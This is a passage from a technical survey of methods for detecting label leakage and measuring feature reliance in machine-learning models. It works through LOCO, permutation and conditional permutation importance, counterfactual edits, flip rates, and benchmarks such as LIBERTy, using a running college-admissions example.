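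Raising the limit to avoid flagging such columns lets more leaks through. The benchmark also included 432 leaks planted in 20 real data sets, and the program found 401. Of the 31 it missed, 16 were noisy copies of the label that had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 with it and looked just like good features.

A leak that affects few rows can also get a low score. The passenger records of the *Titanic* include a number for each recovered body. All 121 passengers with a number died, but there were 1,309 passengers in total, so the presence of a number has an AUROC of only 0.575. A test for values that always occur with the same label catches this leak.

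Two columns can leak the label together even if neither leaks it alone. Suppose an office gives every application two codes, each 0 or 1, that match if the applicant was admitted and differ if not. If each code is 0 for half of the admitted applicants and half of the rejected ones, it has an AUROC of 0.5 and an $L^*$ of zero, but the two codes together always reveal the decision.

Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, tested a screen that examines many columns jointly. Korkmaz planted three leaks in ovarian cancer survival data, including a noisy copy of the outcome. That copy had an AUROC of 0.77, below the screen's single-column limit, which is equivalent to 0.95. The joint test detected a link with the outcome in the data with the leaks ($p=0.0099$) but not in the clean data ($p=0.27$). In simulations with no genuine signal, it flagged 74% of the runs with planted leaks and 6% of the clean runs.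 When the data contained genuine signal, it flagged every run, with or without a leak. A joint test can show that the columns predict the label, but an analyst still has to check whether they do so legitimately.

Free text has no columns to screen, so the analyst has to create some. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) did this for 15 language-model benchmarks, using six surface features of the text. On HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and made-up answers, these features alone reached an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the made-up answers were much longer. Analysts can also search for phrases that state the label. The audit in *Note2Narr*, a study of narratives generated from school counsellors' notes, found no label codes in the text, but it did find wording such as "diagnosed with" in the records of 47 of 224 students. Both methods find only cues that someone thought to look for, so either could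 miss the cue in a reference letter that calls an applicant "the clearest case I have read this year".

Even a perfect screen would not show which columns a particular model uses. Chakravorty and Elsayed kept the DS2OS address column in their final set of five. When they removed it, the F1 for attacks changed by less than 0.001 in all five tree-based models but fell by 0.046 in a model that classifies each record by its nearest neighbours. The column's $L^*$ was 0.333 for all six models.

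## Removing or shuffling the feature on held-out data

An analyst can test whether a model uses a column by removing the column or shuffling its values, then measuring how much worse the model does on held-out data. Different ways of doing this can give very different results for the same model because they measure different things.

The model being tested is the college's best, with log-odds of $2.944R+0.847E$ and 95% accuracy. The comparison model uses only the file and is 70% accurate.

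### Retraining without the feature

One option is to delete the column and train a new model. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines the score as the average increase in loss, which for the rating is

$$\text{LOCO}_R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(D_i,f_{-R}(E_i)\big)-L\big(D_i,f(R_i,E_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $f_{-R}$ is the model trained without the rating, $n$ is the number of held-out cases, and $L$ is the loss, or penalty, for each prediction. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. Retraining without $R$ lowers accuracy from 95% to 70%, while retraining without $E$ leaves it at 95%.

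Retraining without the column shows how well the college could have done if the column had never existed. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that the resulting score depends on two models, so it does not show how much either one relies on the feature. Suppose the file evidence also agreed with the decision 95% of the time. If the original model copied the rating and ignored the file, the retrained model could use the file instead, and retraining would show no drop.

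Retraining also requires the training data and the training method, which a college that had bought its model would probably not have.

### Shuffling the feature at test time

Permutation importance keeps the model and changes the data. The analyst shuffles the ratings among the held-out applicants, so that each has someone else's rating beside their own file and decision, and runs the model again. If $\pi(i)$ is the applicant whose rating goes to applicant $i$, the score is

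$$\text{PI}_R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(D_i,f(R_{\pi(i)},E_i)\big)-L\big(D_i,f(R_i,E_i)\big)\Big].$$

A shuffled rating matches the decision half the time. The original model still bases its predictions on the rating, so its accuracy falls to 50%, below the retrained model's 70%. Shuffling $E$ changes no decisions, so accuracy stays at 95%.

Fisher and colleagues divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before it and call the result model reliance. A value of 1 means no reliance. With the error rate as the loss, the college's model has a reliance of $0.50/0.05=10$ on the rating and 1 on the evidence. Their estimate averages over all pairs of different cases, so it doesn't depend on a single random shuffle.

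The choice of loss also matters. Shuffling $E$ changes no decisions, but it does change the predicted chances of admission, and the average log loss rises from 0.263 to 0.312 bits. A test based on accuracy would miss this change, which would matter to a college that used the model to rank applicants.

### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among cases that are alike in other respects. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed the method. At the college, it means shuffling ratings separately for applicants with favourable evidence and for those with unfavourable evidence. The formula is the same as before, with the restriction that $E_{\pi(i)}=E_i$.

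Among applicants with favourable evidence, 68% have a favourable rating and 70% got in. A rating shuffled within this group matches the decision with probability

$$0.68\times0.70+0.32\times0.30=0.572,$$

and the figure is the same for the other group. The model's accuracy therefore falls to 57.2%, rather than 50%, because the shuffled rating still carries the information it shares with the file.

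This test measures how much the model depends on what the rating adds to the file. Strobl and colleagues use a study of hospitals to illustrate why that can be the right thing to measure. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also had more deaths, but the link disappeared once the comparison accounted for how ill the patients were.

However, conditional permutation can miss a model's reliance on a feature. If a reader rated applicants by a fixed rule, identical files would always get identical ratings. Shuffling ratings among applicants with identical files would then change nothing, even for a model that copied the rating and never used the file.

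Real files rarely match exactly. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a common solution, which is to predict the feature from the other columns and shuffle only the prediction errors. This works badly for a rating that can only be −1 or +1. The average rating is 0.36 for files with favourable evidence and −0.36 for files with unfavourable evidence, so a favourable rating on a file with unfavourable evidence has an error of 1.36. Adding that error to the average for files with favourable evidence gives an impossible rating of 1.72.

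Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues show in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) that the method can also produce out-of-range values for continuous features. To prevent this, they convert each feature to the matching position on a normal curve, shuffle the errors there, and convert back, which keeps every value within its original range. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the way the features depend on one another fits a model called a Gaussian copula.

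### Blanking the feature as it will be blank in use

If the rating will be missing when the model is in use, the most direct test is to replace it with whatever the live system will enter. If that is a blank value $b$, the model's output for applicant $i$ is $f(b,E_i)$.

Replacing every rating with 0, midway between the two possible values, gives log-odds of $0.847E$ and an accuracy of 70%. If the software instead records a missing rating as unfavourable, then $R=-1$ for everyone and the log-odds are always negative, so the model rejects every applicant and is right 50% of the time. Even 0 may not be neutral in another kind of model. For example, a decision tree that splits on whether the rating is above 0 would treat 0 as an unfavourable rating.

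*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that there are many ways to remove a feature, and some implicitly assume a different data distribution. The analyst therefore needs to represent the removed feature exactly as the live system represents a missing value. In text, even a placeholder can become a new cue.

Replacing the rating with a neutral value and retraining without it both give 70% accuracy here, but only because the two features are independent given the decision. At the second college, where the committee looked only at the rating, the best model gives no weight to the evidence in the file. Blanking the rating leaves that model with log-odds of zero for everyone, so it guesses and scores 50%. A model retrained without the rating would learn to use the evidence in the file and score 70%.

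### Scoring the cases where the rating was wrong

An analyst can also leave the data alone and score only the held-out cases in which the feature and the label disagree:

$$\text{accuracy}_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat D_i=D_i\big],\qquad S=\{i:R_i\ne D_i\}.$$

Here $\hat D_i$ is the model's decision, and the bracketed term is 1 when that decision is correct. At the college, $S$ contains 5% of applicants. The model is wrong about every applicant in $S$ and right about everyone else. The file-only model is correct for 70% of applicants in both groups.

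This helps explain the result of ordinary shuffling, which raises the share of misleading ratings from 5% to 50%. The model is right exactly when the shuffled rating matches the decision.

A score of 0% on these cases shows which feature the model relies on, but it doesn't show that the model is badly made, because any model that reaches the best possible accuracy of 95% with these two features must score 0% on these cases.

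The main difficulty is a shortage of cases. Out of 1,000 held-out applicants, only about 50 would have a misleading rating, and a score of 70% on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 13 points. A leak that matches the label every time, like the two spellings of zero in Edge-IIoTset, leaves no misleading cases to test. The exceptions may also be unusual. If the committee overruled ratings because of interviews that the file doesn't mention, even a model that read files well could do poorly on those cases.

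| Test | Model using both features | File-only model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 70% |
| Retrain without $R$ | 70% | 70% |
| Shuffle $R$ | 50% | 70% |
| Shuffle $R$ among applicants with the same $E$ | 57.2% | 70% |
| Blank $R$ with a neutral value | 70% | 70% |
| Blank $R$ with a value read as "low" | 50% | 70% |
| Score only the cases where $R$ is wrong | 0% | 70% |
| Shuffle $E$ | 95% | 50% |

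### Copies and related fields

Suppose the college's database stores the rating twice, in two identical columns, and training splits the weight equally between them. The log-odds become $1.472R_1+1.472R_2+0.847E$, which gives the same predictions as before.

Retraining without one copy has no effect on accuracy, because the other copy takes over its weight. Shuffling one copy has a smaller effect than shuffling the only copy did. Half the applicants get the value they had before, and the model is right for 95% of them. For the other half, the two copies cancel out, so the model falls back on the evidence and is right for 70%:

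$$0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.70=0.825.$$

The drop is 12.5 points, compared with 45 when there was one column, even though the model relies on the reader's verdict exactly as much as before.

| Test with two equal copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Retrain without one copy | 95% |
| Shuffle one copy | 82.5% |
| Shuffle both copies, each in a different order | 60% |
| Shuffle both copies in the same order | 50% |
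| Retrain without both copies | 70% |

The result for a single copy also depends on how training divided the weight. If one copy had two thirds of the weight, shuffling that copy would lower accuracy to 50%, and shuffling the other would change no decisions. With three equal copies, shuffling any one of them would change no decisions, because the other two together would outweigh it. An analyst testing one column at a time would then conclude that the model did not need the rating.

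*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) reports that permutation importance in random forests depends on the size of a group of correlated features. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* warns that permutation importance can be low when different combinations of features support the same prediction, and cites a study of gene activity in prostate cancer as an example.

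Fisher and colleagues suggest reporting the range of reliance among all models that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. With two copies of the rating, a model that is right 95% of the time can have a reliance on the first copy anywhere from 1, if it uses only the second, to 10, if it uses only the first. Their definition also allows a group of columns to count as one feature, and every such model has a reliance of 10 on the two copies together.

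Related fields must therefore be perturbed together. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives the formula for shuffling a group $G$ of columns:

$$\text{GPFI}_G=\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\tilde X_G,X_{-G}),Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Here $\tilde X_G$ is the group's values, all taken from one other randomly chosen case, $X_{-G}$ is the rest of the original case, and $Y$ is the original case's label. Because the group's values all come from the same case, they stay consistent with each other. Analysts can also retrain the model without the group, a method that *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) calls leave-one-group-out importance.

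Deciding which columns belong in the group is harder. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) suggests clustering correlated variables. That would help with exact copies, but a rating based on a file also correlates with the file, so a loose cut-off could group the summary with the underlying evidence. Grouping columns by origin makes more sense. The reader's score, its percentile and the reader's written comments belong together because they record the same verdict.

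### The objection that shuffling creates impossible cases

Shuffling one feature can produce impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men. The model was never trained on such cases, so its output may be weak evidence of how it treats real people. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) published the argument in a journal as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

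Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with two strongly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of which only $x_1$ affected the outcome. Where there was plenty of data, a random forest's predictions followed $x_1$. Where one feature was high and the other low, there was no data, so the trees' predictions were based on distant cases and varied with both features. Shuffling $x_2$ moved many cases into these empty regions, which made $x_2$ look important.

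In a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 cases, two features with a correlation of 0.9 ranked above three others with equally large effects, and often above one with a 20% larger effect. The error appeared in random forests and neural networks but not in linear regression, so it required both correlated features and a flexible model.

Some of the disagreement is about what importance means. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases* accepts that an irrelevant feature can score highly because it is correlated with a relevant one, but calls this "not outright wrong" because there are different concepts of importance. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) treats such scores as false positives and shows, for linear regression, that they persist however large the test set is. They are false positives if the question is whether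 the feature is relevant to the outcome in the world. But if a fitted regression has given some weight to an irrelevant column, its output depends on that column, and a test of reliance should detect it.

The random forest is a harder case, because its dependence on $x_2$ was mostly confined to inputs that do not occur. Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining or conditional permutation, which keep the model close to real data. They acknowledge that both methods lower the scores of correlated features, because one feature can make up for the loss of another.

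Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this understatement as worrying as the impossible cases. In a linear model with weight $\beta$ on one of two standardised features whose correlation is $\rho$, they show that the conditional score is proportional to

$$\beta^2(1-\rho^2).$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the score is 19% of its value at zero correlation, even though the model uses the feature in exactly the same way. An alternative is to move each feature a short distance at a time and add up the changes in the model's output. This suits a continuous measurement better than a two-valued rating, where the smallest possible step is from one verdict to the other.

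Another response is to check whether shuffling a feature has produced cases too unlike the data. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) does this for random forests by adding a column of random numbers before training. It then tests whether shuffling a real feature moves cases further from the training cases that determine their predictions than shuffling the random column does. If it does not, the ordinary score is probably safe to use. The test identified strongly correlated features in small simulations but worked less well as the number of features grew from 10 to 250.

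In the admissions example, shuffling the rating creates no impossible applicants, because the rating and the evidence already disagree for 32% of applicants. Shuffling raises that to 50%. Shuffling one of two copies of the rating does create impossible applicants, because a real applicant's two copies always agree. The copies disagree in half of the cases behind the 82.5% figure, so that figure depends on how the model combines them. A tree that used only the first copy would score 50% when that copy was shuffled and 95% when the other was.

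Shuffling the copies together avoids this problem. Hooker and Mentch also favour handling correlated features jointly, and say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle them in pairs and then retrain. But an analyst testing one particular model has to skip the retraining. The cases where the rating was wrong are then a useful check on the shuffled score, because they are all real.

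### Employment tribunal claims

Text is harder to perturb, because a leaked verdict can appear in many phrases. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models predicted whether a claim won, lost or had some other outcome. Their inputs were a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts. A language model extracted both from judgments written after the tribunal had decided. The prompt for the summaries was written to exclude outcomes, but some hints remained.

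The researchers tested the models on 1,128 claims whose outcomes an expert had labelled by reading the full judgments. Two law PhD students read the short inputs, and at least one of them marked 289 of the claims as revealing the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers did substantially better on these claims than on the rest. The exception's scores on the two groups differed by only 0.01. It counted single words, so it could not recognise a phrase such as "judgment for claimant".

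This gap suggests that the models used the cues, but the marked claims may have been easier for other reasons. To test the cues directly, the researchers took their best model, which scored each claim by its three-word phrases, and had a language model review all 5,000 phrases in its vocabulary. The language model flagged 200 as likely to reveal the outcome, including "claimant failed to". The researchers compared four versions by macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

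| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases masked in the test claims | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.07 |

The 200 phrases were nearly enough on their own, with a score above the roughly 51 that the two law students reached from the same inputs. Yet masking them lowered the original model's score by only 1.4 points. Watson and colleagues take that drop as evidence that the model relied on the phrases, and the small loss after retraining as evidence that genuine legal signals remain without the shortcuts.

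A less reassuring possibility is that some of the remaining 4,800 phrases reveal the outcome in different words, so the masking removed only some of the cues. As with the copies of the rating, removing highly predictive features can have little effect on performance if other features carry the same information. Scoring the retrained model separately on the marked and unmarked claims would help settle this, because a large remaining gap would suggest that the list missed some cues.

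The list may also include legitimate evidence. For example, the flagged phrase "unauthorised deduction from" counted towards a win, but it names a type of claim that a worker could write on the form before any hearing. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on 73%. The language model's labels matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. The researchers argue that the list doesn't need to be exact as long as it covers the strongest cues, but its errors make a small drop hard to interpret.

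A better test would use documents written before the decision, such as the original claim forms, but researchers can rarely get them. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse when trained on such documents than on summaries of judgments. They add that early documents may also lack legally relevant facts, so the missing leak may not explain the whole drop.

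## Editing the feature in a single case

Perturbing a column across held-out data gives one figure for the whole data set. An analyst can also change only the rating in a single application and compare the model's outputs for the original and edited versions. This counterfactual edit requires no labels or training data, so it works on a model the college has bought or on a language model given the application in its prompt.

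### The effect of a feature on the output

The difference between the two outputs is the individual causal effect of the feature. If $f(R,E)$ is the model's predicted chance of admission, the rating's effect for applicant $i$ is

$$\Delta_R(i)=f(+1,E_i)-f(-1,E_i).$$

The mean over all applicants is the average causal effect. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, write it as

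$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(C=c')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(C=c)\big].$$

Here $C$ is a concept in the text $X$, such as work experience, and $c$ and $c'$ are two of its values. The expression $do(C=c')$ means setting the concept to $c'$, rather than selecting cases that already have that value.

At the college, comparing groups of applicants and editing a single applicant's file produce very different results. The best model predicts an average chance of 70% for applicants with favourable evidence and 30% for the others, a gap of 40 points. But editing the evidence from unfavourable to favourable raises an applicant's predicted chance by only 8.7 points. The rest of the gap arises because applicants with favourable evidence also tend to have good ratings. Editing the rating raises the predicted chance by 86.9 points. These are effects on the model's output, and they don't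 show what the committee would have done if it had seen a different rating.

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat D(x_i)\neq\hat D(x_i')\big],$$

where $x_i'$ is the edited version of case $x_i$ and $\hat D$ is the model's decision. Reversing $R$ flips every decision of the college's best model, and reversing $E$ flips none. For the file-only model, it is the other way round.

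Like accuracy, the flip rate misses effects that don't change a decision, such as the 8.7 points for the file evidence. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did, but changing a biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. Most biographies were too far from the decision boundary for this shift to change the answer. An analyst should therefore record the model's probabilities, if available, as well as its decisions.

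### Running the audit

The analyst first chooses a random sample of real applications, which gives a flip rate that applies to the college's applicants. Borderline applications are also useful because small effects can flip them, but they should be counted separately. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which edits factors such as the cost of an action and the severity of a harm, picked its cases for their sensitivity, so its flip rates don't describe typical cases.

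Next comes an edit to the summary alone. The analyst changes the rating and leaves the grades, essays and references as they are.

The analyst then edits only the underlying evidence, for example by replacing a strong file with a weak one while keeping the rating the same. Without this comparison, a large effect of the rating is hard to interpret, because the model may respond strongly to everything in the application.

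Crossing the two edits gives four versions of each application. The table compares the college's best model and the file-only model with a third model, which admits an applicant only if both the rating and the evidence are favourable.

| Rating $R$ | Evidence $E$ | Best model | File-only model | Model that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | admit | admit | admit |
| +1 | −1 | admit | reject | reject |
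| −1 | +1 | reject | admit | reject |
| −1 | −1 | reject | reject | reject |

Editing only one feature can mislead an analyst about the model that needs both a favourable rating and favourable evidence to admit an applicant. For the 34% of applicants whose rating and evidence are both unfavourable, neither edit alone changes the decision, so the model seems to use neither feature. Making both edits gets the applicant admitted.

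If the summary is a number, the analyst can change it in steps and note where the decision changes. Suppose readers score applicants from 0 to 100, and the model's formula converts the score linearly to $R$, from $R=-1$ at 0 to $R=+1$ at 100. The model then admits applicants with a favourable file if they score at least 36, and those with an unfavourable file if they score at least 65. The file can change the decision only for scores from 36 to 64. Changing the score in steps also reveals a cut-off, such as the 40 marks at the cookery school, because the output jumps there and is flat elsewhere.

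Finally, the analyst compares the effects of the edits. The result depends on the size of each edit, since swapping an entire file is a bigger change than moving a score by one point. One fair choice is to move each feature from a low value to a high value that is about equally common among real applicants.

### Telling an effect from noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a decision can change even when the prompt doesn't. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs with identical input. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a judgment for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

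This background rate, which the researchers call the instability floor, can swamp a real effect. Suppose a model admits an applicant with probability $p$ before an edit and $q$ after it. With one run of each version, the chance of a flip is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]+(q-p)^2.$$

Half of the part in square brackets is the average of the floors for the two versions, and the edit adds only the square of its effect. If the edit raises the chance of admission from 30% to 40%, the expected flip rate is 46%, and 45 percentage points of that are noise. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no effect.

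At temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, three of four models on the researchers' own computer no longer gave different answers when rerun. A model on a commercial server still did in 22 of 960 comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs lowered the main model's floor by 39%.

Some effects are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), adding influences to the prompt shifted choices in triage dilemmas by 15.0 percentage points on average, while rerunning the original prompts shifted them by 1.1.

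A model may also react to any change in wording, and rerunning the same prompt does not measure this source of noise. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. In a separate set of 24 comparisons on clinical triage, 14 edits had effects larger than rerun noise, but 12 of those effects were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

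A paraphrase used as a control has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of the text that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and 87% of the answers flipped in one model and 96% in another. An admissions audit could change the applicant's file number as a harmless control for changing the score, and ask the model to report the score to check that it had read the edited field.

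### Testing the direction of the flips

If the rating matters, raising it should mostly turn rejections into admissions, while noise should produce flips in both directions. McNemar's test uses this difference. Suppose an analyst runs 400 applications through a language model twice, once with an unfavourable rating and once with a favourable one. The decision changes for 64 applicants, of whom 60 get in only with the favourable rating and 4 only with the unfavourable one. If the rating had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and about 32 would go in each direction. With $b$ changes one way and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

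$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-4)^2}{64}=49.$$

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 49 almost never. If 32 decisions had changed each way, the flip rate would still have been 16%, but the statistic would have been zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact version of the test, which calculates the probability of such a split directly by treating each change as a fair coin toss. This version is safer when few decisions change.

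The analyst has to compare favourable with unfavourable ratings, not original with reversed ones. Reversing every rating at the college would change half of the decisions from admission to rejection and the other half the opposite way. These changes would cancel, so the statistic would be zero even though the model copies the rating.

McNemar's test does not measure the size of the effect. Here the favourable rating raises the admission rate by 56 in 400, or 14 percentage points. The test can also miss a feature that helps some applicants and harms as many others, so the individual flips are worth looking at.

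### Editing free text

A rating in its own field is easy to edit exactly, but free text may repeat the verdict. A reader who gave an applicant 9 out of 10 may also have written that the essay was among the year's best. If the analyst changes the 9 to a 3 but leaves that sentence unchanged, the model can still infer the original verdict from it. The measured effect will be too small, as it was after shuffling one of two copies of the rating.

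Fields that depend on the rating should change with it, such as a percentile computed from it or a note that the applicant earned an interview because of it. The grades and essays should stay the same, because the reader based the rating on them. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to make these choices for tables of personal data. The model is instructed to change only fields that the edited one could plausibly affect, and a program checks that the new record has the right format. The model gets no causal rules, so the edited record depends on its guesses about which fields affect others.

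An editor can also change things it should have left alone. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude Opus to change the gender in short biographies, with instructions to keep even awkward phrasing. Another model, Claude Sonnet, judged each rewrite. Automatic checks tested, for example, whether the gendered words matched the target and whether the length stayed between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. The researchers discarded rewrites that failed. This keeps bad edits out of the results, but it also removes the texts that are hardest to edit, which may not be typical.

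*iFlip* (2026) scores edited texts on their similarity to the original and on their fluency. An edited text can score high on similarity and still contain a small but important change, such as a lost "not". Nikolaos Ignatiadis suggested another check for *RATE* (2024), a method for explaining the models that score chatbots' answers. The analyst rewrites the text to change a feature, then rewrites it again to change the feature back. The output should return to about where it started. If it doesn't, the rewriting itself has affected the output.

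A pair of CVs in LIBERTy shows why such checks matter. The edit was meant to change only the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but it also added a mention of opportunities to lead teams. A model that rated the new CV higher might be responding to the leadership experience.

### When the edited case could not exist

Like shuffling, editing a feature can produce cases that the model will never be given. This is not a serious problem at the college, because the rating and the evidence already disagree in 32% of files.

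Editing a summary without changing the values it summarises is a serious problem when the summary is an exact total. If a cookery student's marks add up to 35, changing the recorded total to 42 creates an impossible record. Real training records contain no such case, so the model's output may be arbitrary. A language model might treat the mismatched total as a typing error, and the edit would then understate how much the model relies on correct totals.

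*Thought Branches* (2025) reports a similar result from editing sentences in a model's written reasoning rather than its input. Handwritten replacements often fitted badly with the surrounding text, and the model tended to ignore or quickly overwrite them. Replacements the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects.

The analyst could keep the records realistic by changing the marks and the total together, but such records can't distinguish a model that uses the total from one that adds up the five marks, because both make the same predictions whenever the total is correct. The difference can affect future predictions only if some totals will be missing or wrong. In that case, records with such totals are realistic, and the analyst should test the model on them.

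### LIBERTy: explanations compared with known effects

When a score has its own field, an analyst can edit it and measure the effect directly. Concepts such as experience or education are harder to edit because they are spread through a text, so several methods try to estimate their effects in other ways. To test those methods, Toker and colleagues created three kinds of text for which they could construct counterfactual versions: CV statements, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and interviews with nurses.

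They started with a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and gave each concept an equation. In the CVs, for instance, the level of work experience $W$, from 0 to 2, depends on age group $A$, education $E_d$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$W=\min\big(2,\max(0,\text{round}(0.5A+0.3E_d+\varepsilon))\big).$$

GPT-4o then wrote a statement from the concept values, a short persona, and a template based on real personal statements. To make a counterfactual, the researchers kept the persona, the template and all the noise, changed one concept, recalculated every concept that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again at temperature 0. For an applicant in the middle age group ($A=1$) with $\varepsilon=0.2$, changing a bachelor's degree ($E_d=1$) to a doctorate ($E_d=3$) raises the sum from 1.0 to 1.6. This moves work experience from level 1 (6 to 10 years) to level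 2 (11 to 25 years), and the new statement includes both changes.

In the symptom descriptions, the disease comes first in the graph and determines the symptoms. Some symptoms affect others, so adding sensitivity to light can also make the headache worse.

The reference effect is the difference between a model's outputs for the two texts. It includes the consequences of the edit, such as the extra experience, whereas an audit that changes a rating and holds everything else fixed measures only the direct effect.

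LIBERTy scores an explanation method in two ways. Error distance is the average of three measures of how far the method's estimates are from the reference effects, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a given output, and 1 is perfect.

The team explained the outputs of three smaller models trained on the task (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two language models that received only instructions (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). One group of methods used another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text. Matching methods searched for an existing text that resembled the original but had the new value of the concept. Concept attribution methods used the model's internal activity to estimate how much each concept contributed to its predictions.

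| Method | Error distance, single cases | Order-faithfulness, single cases | Order-faithfulness, overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated edits | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Concept attributions | – | – | 0.41 |

The last column averages the three data sets. For concept attributions, which rank concepts overall and do not explain single cases, it covers only the three trained models. The best matching method compared texts using a DeBERTa model trained on the task, which may have helped it explain the DeBERTa model under test. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 for that model and 0.70 for GPT-4o, where it was still slightly ahead of the other methods.

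The weak result for generated edits reverses an earlier finding. Generated edits had beaten matching on *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews with counterfactuals written by people. Toker and colleagues argue that they scored well there because language models edit text much as people do. LIBERTy's counterfactuals come from its equations, which the editing model has no access to.

Another possible reason is that GPT-4o rewrote each reference text from scratch, so some of the reference effect may come from incidental changes such as the added leadership experience. An editor that changed only the concept would score lower for omitting those changes, so the result is weak evidence against editing a score that has its own field.

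The wording of the editing prompt also affected the scores. In a comparison on CVs with the three trained models, a prompt that named only the concept to change had the worst error distance, 0.59, and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. A prompt that listed all the concepts in the CV had the best scores, with an error distance of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58. The main experiments used a different prompt, which specified which concepts to hold fixed and which might need to change. It scored 0.57 and 0.54 in this comparison.

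LIBERTy can also show whether a model relies on a concept more or less than its training data justify, because the equations give each concept's true effect on the label. The trained DeBERTa model relied on education almost as much as the data justified, with a sensitivity of 1.30 against a true effect of 1.36. It made little use of work experience, with a sensitivity of 0.29 against a true effect of 0.87. Both measures add up the changes in the class probabilities.

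The synthetic texts limit how far these results generalize. GPT-4o may state a concept more plainly than an applicant would, and it was also one of the five models tested. Human annotators rated the pairs of texts 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as an original and its counterfactual. But they could find or infer only 84.7% of the intended concept values in the CVs, compared with 100% in the symptom descriptions. The causal graphs are also simplified. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for comparing explanation methods, since the aim is to measure effects inside a model, not in the labour market.

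### Averaging over edits to remove a shortcut

The same edits can reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut without retraining. Matton and colleagues call their method counterfactual test-time augmentation. It creates a version of the input for each possible value of the shortcut, runs the model on all of them, and takes a weighted average:

$$f_w(x)=\sum_{s}w_s(x)\,f\big(\tau(x,s)\big).$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is input $x$ edited so that the shortcut has value $s$, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. If the weights do not depend on the shortcut's value in $x$, neither does the result.

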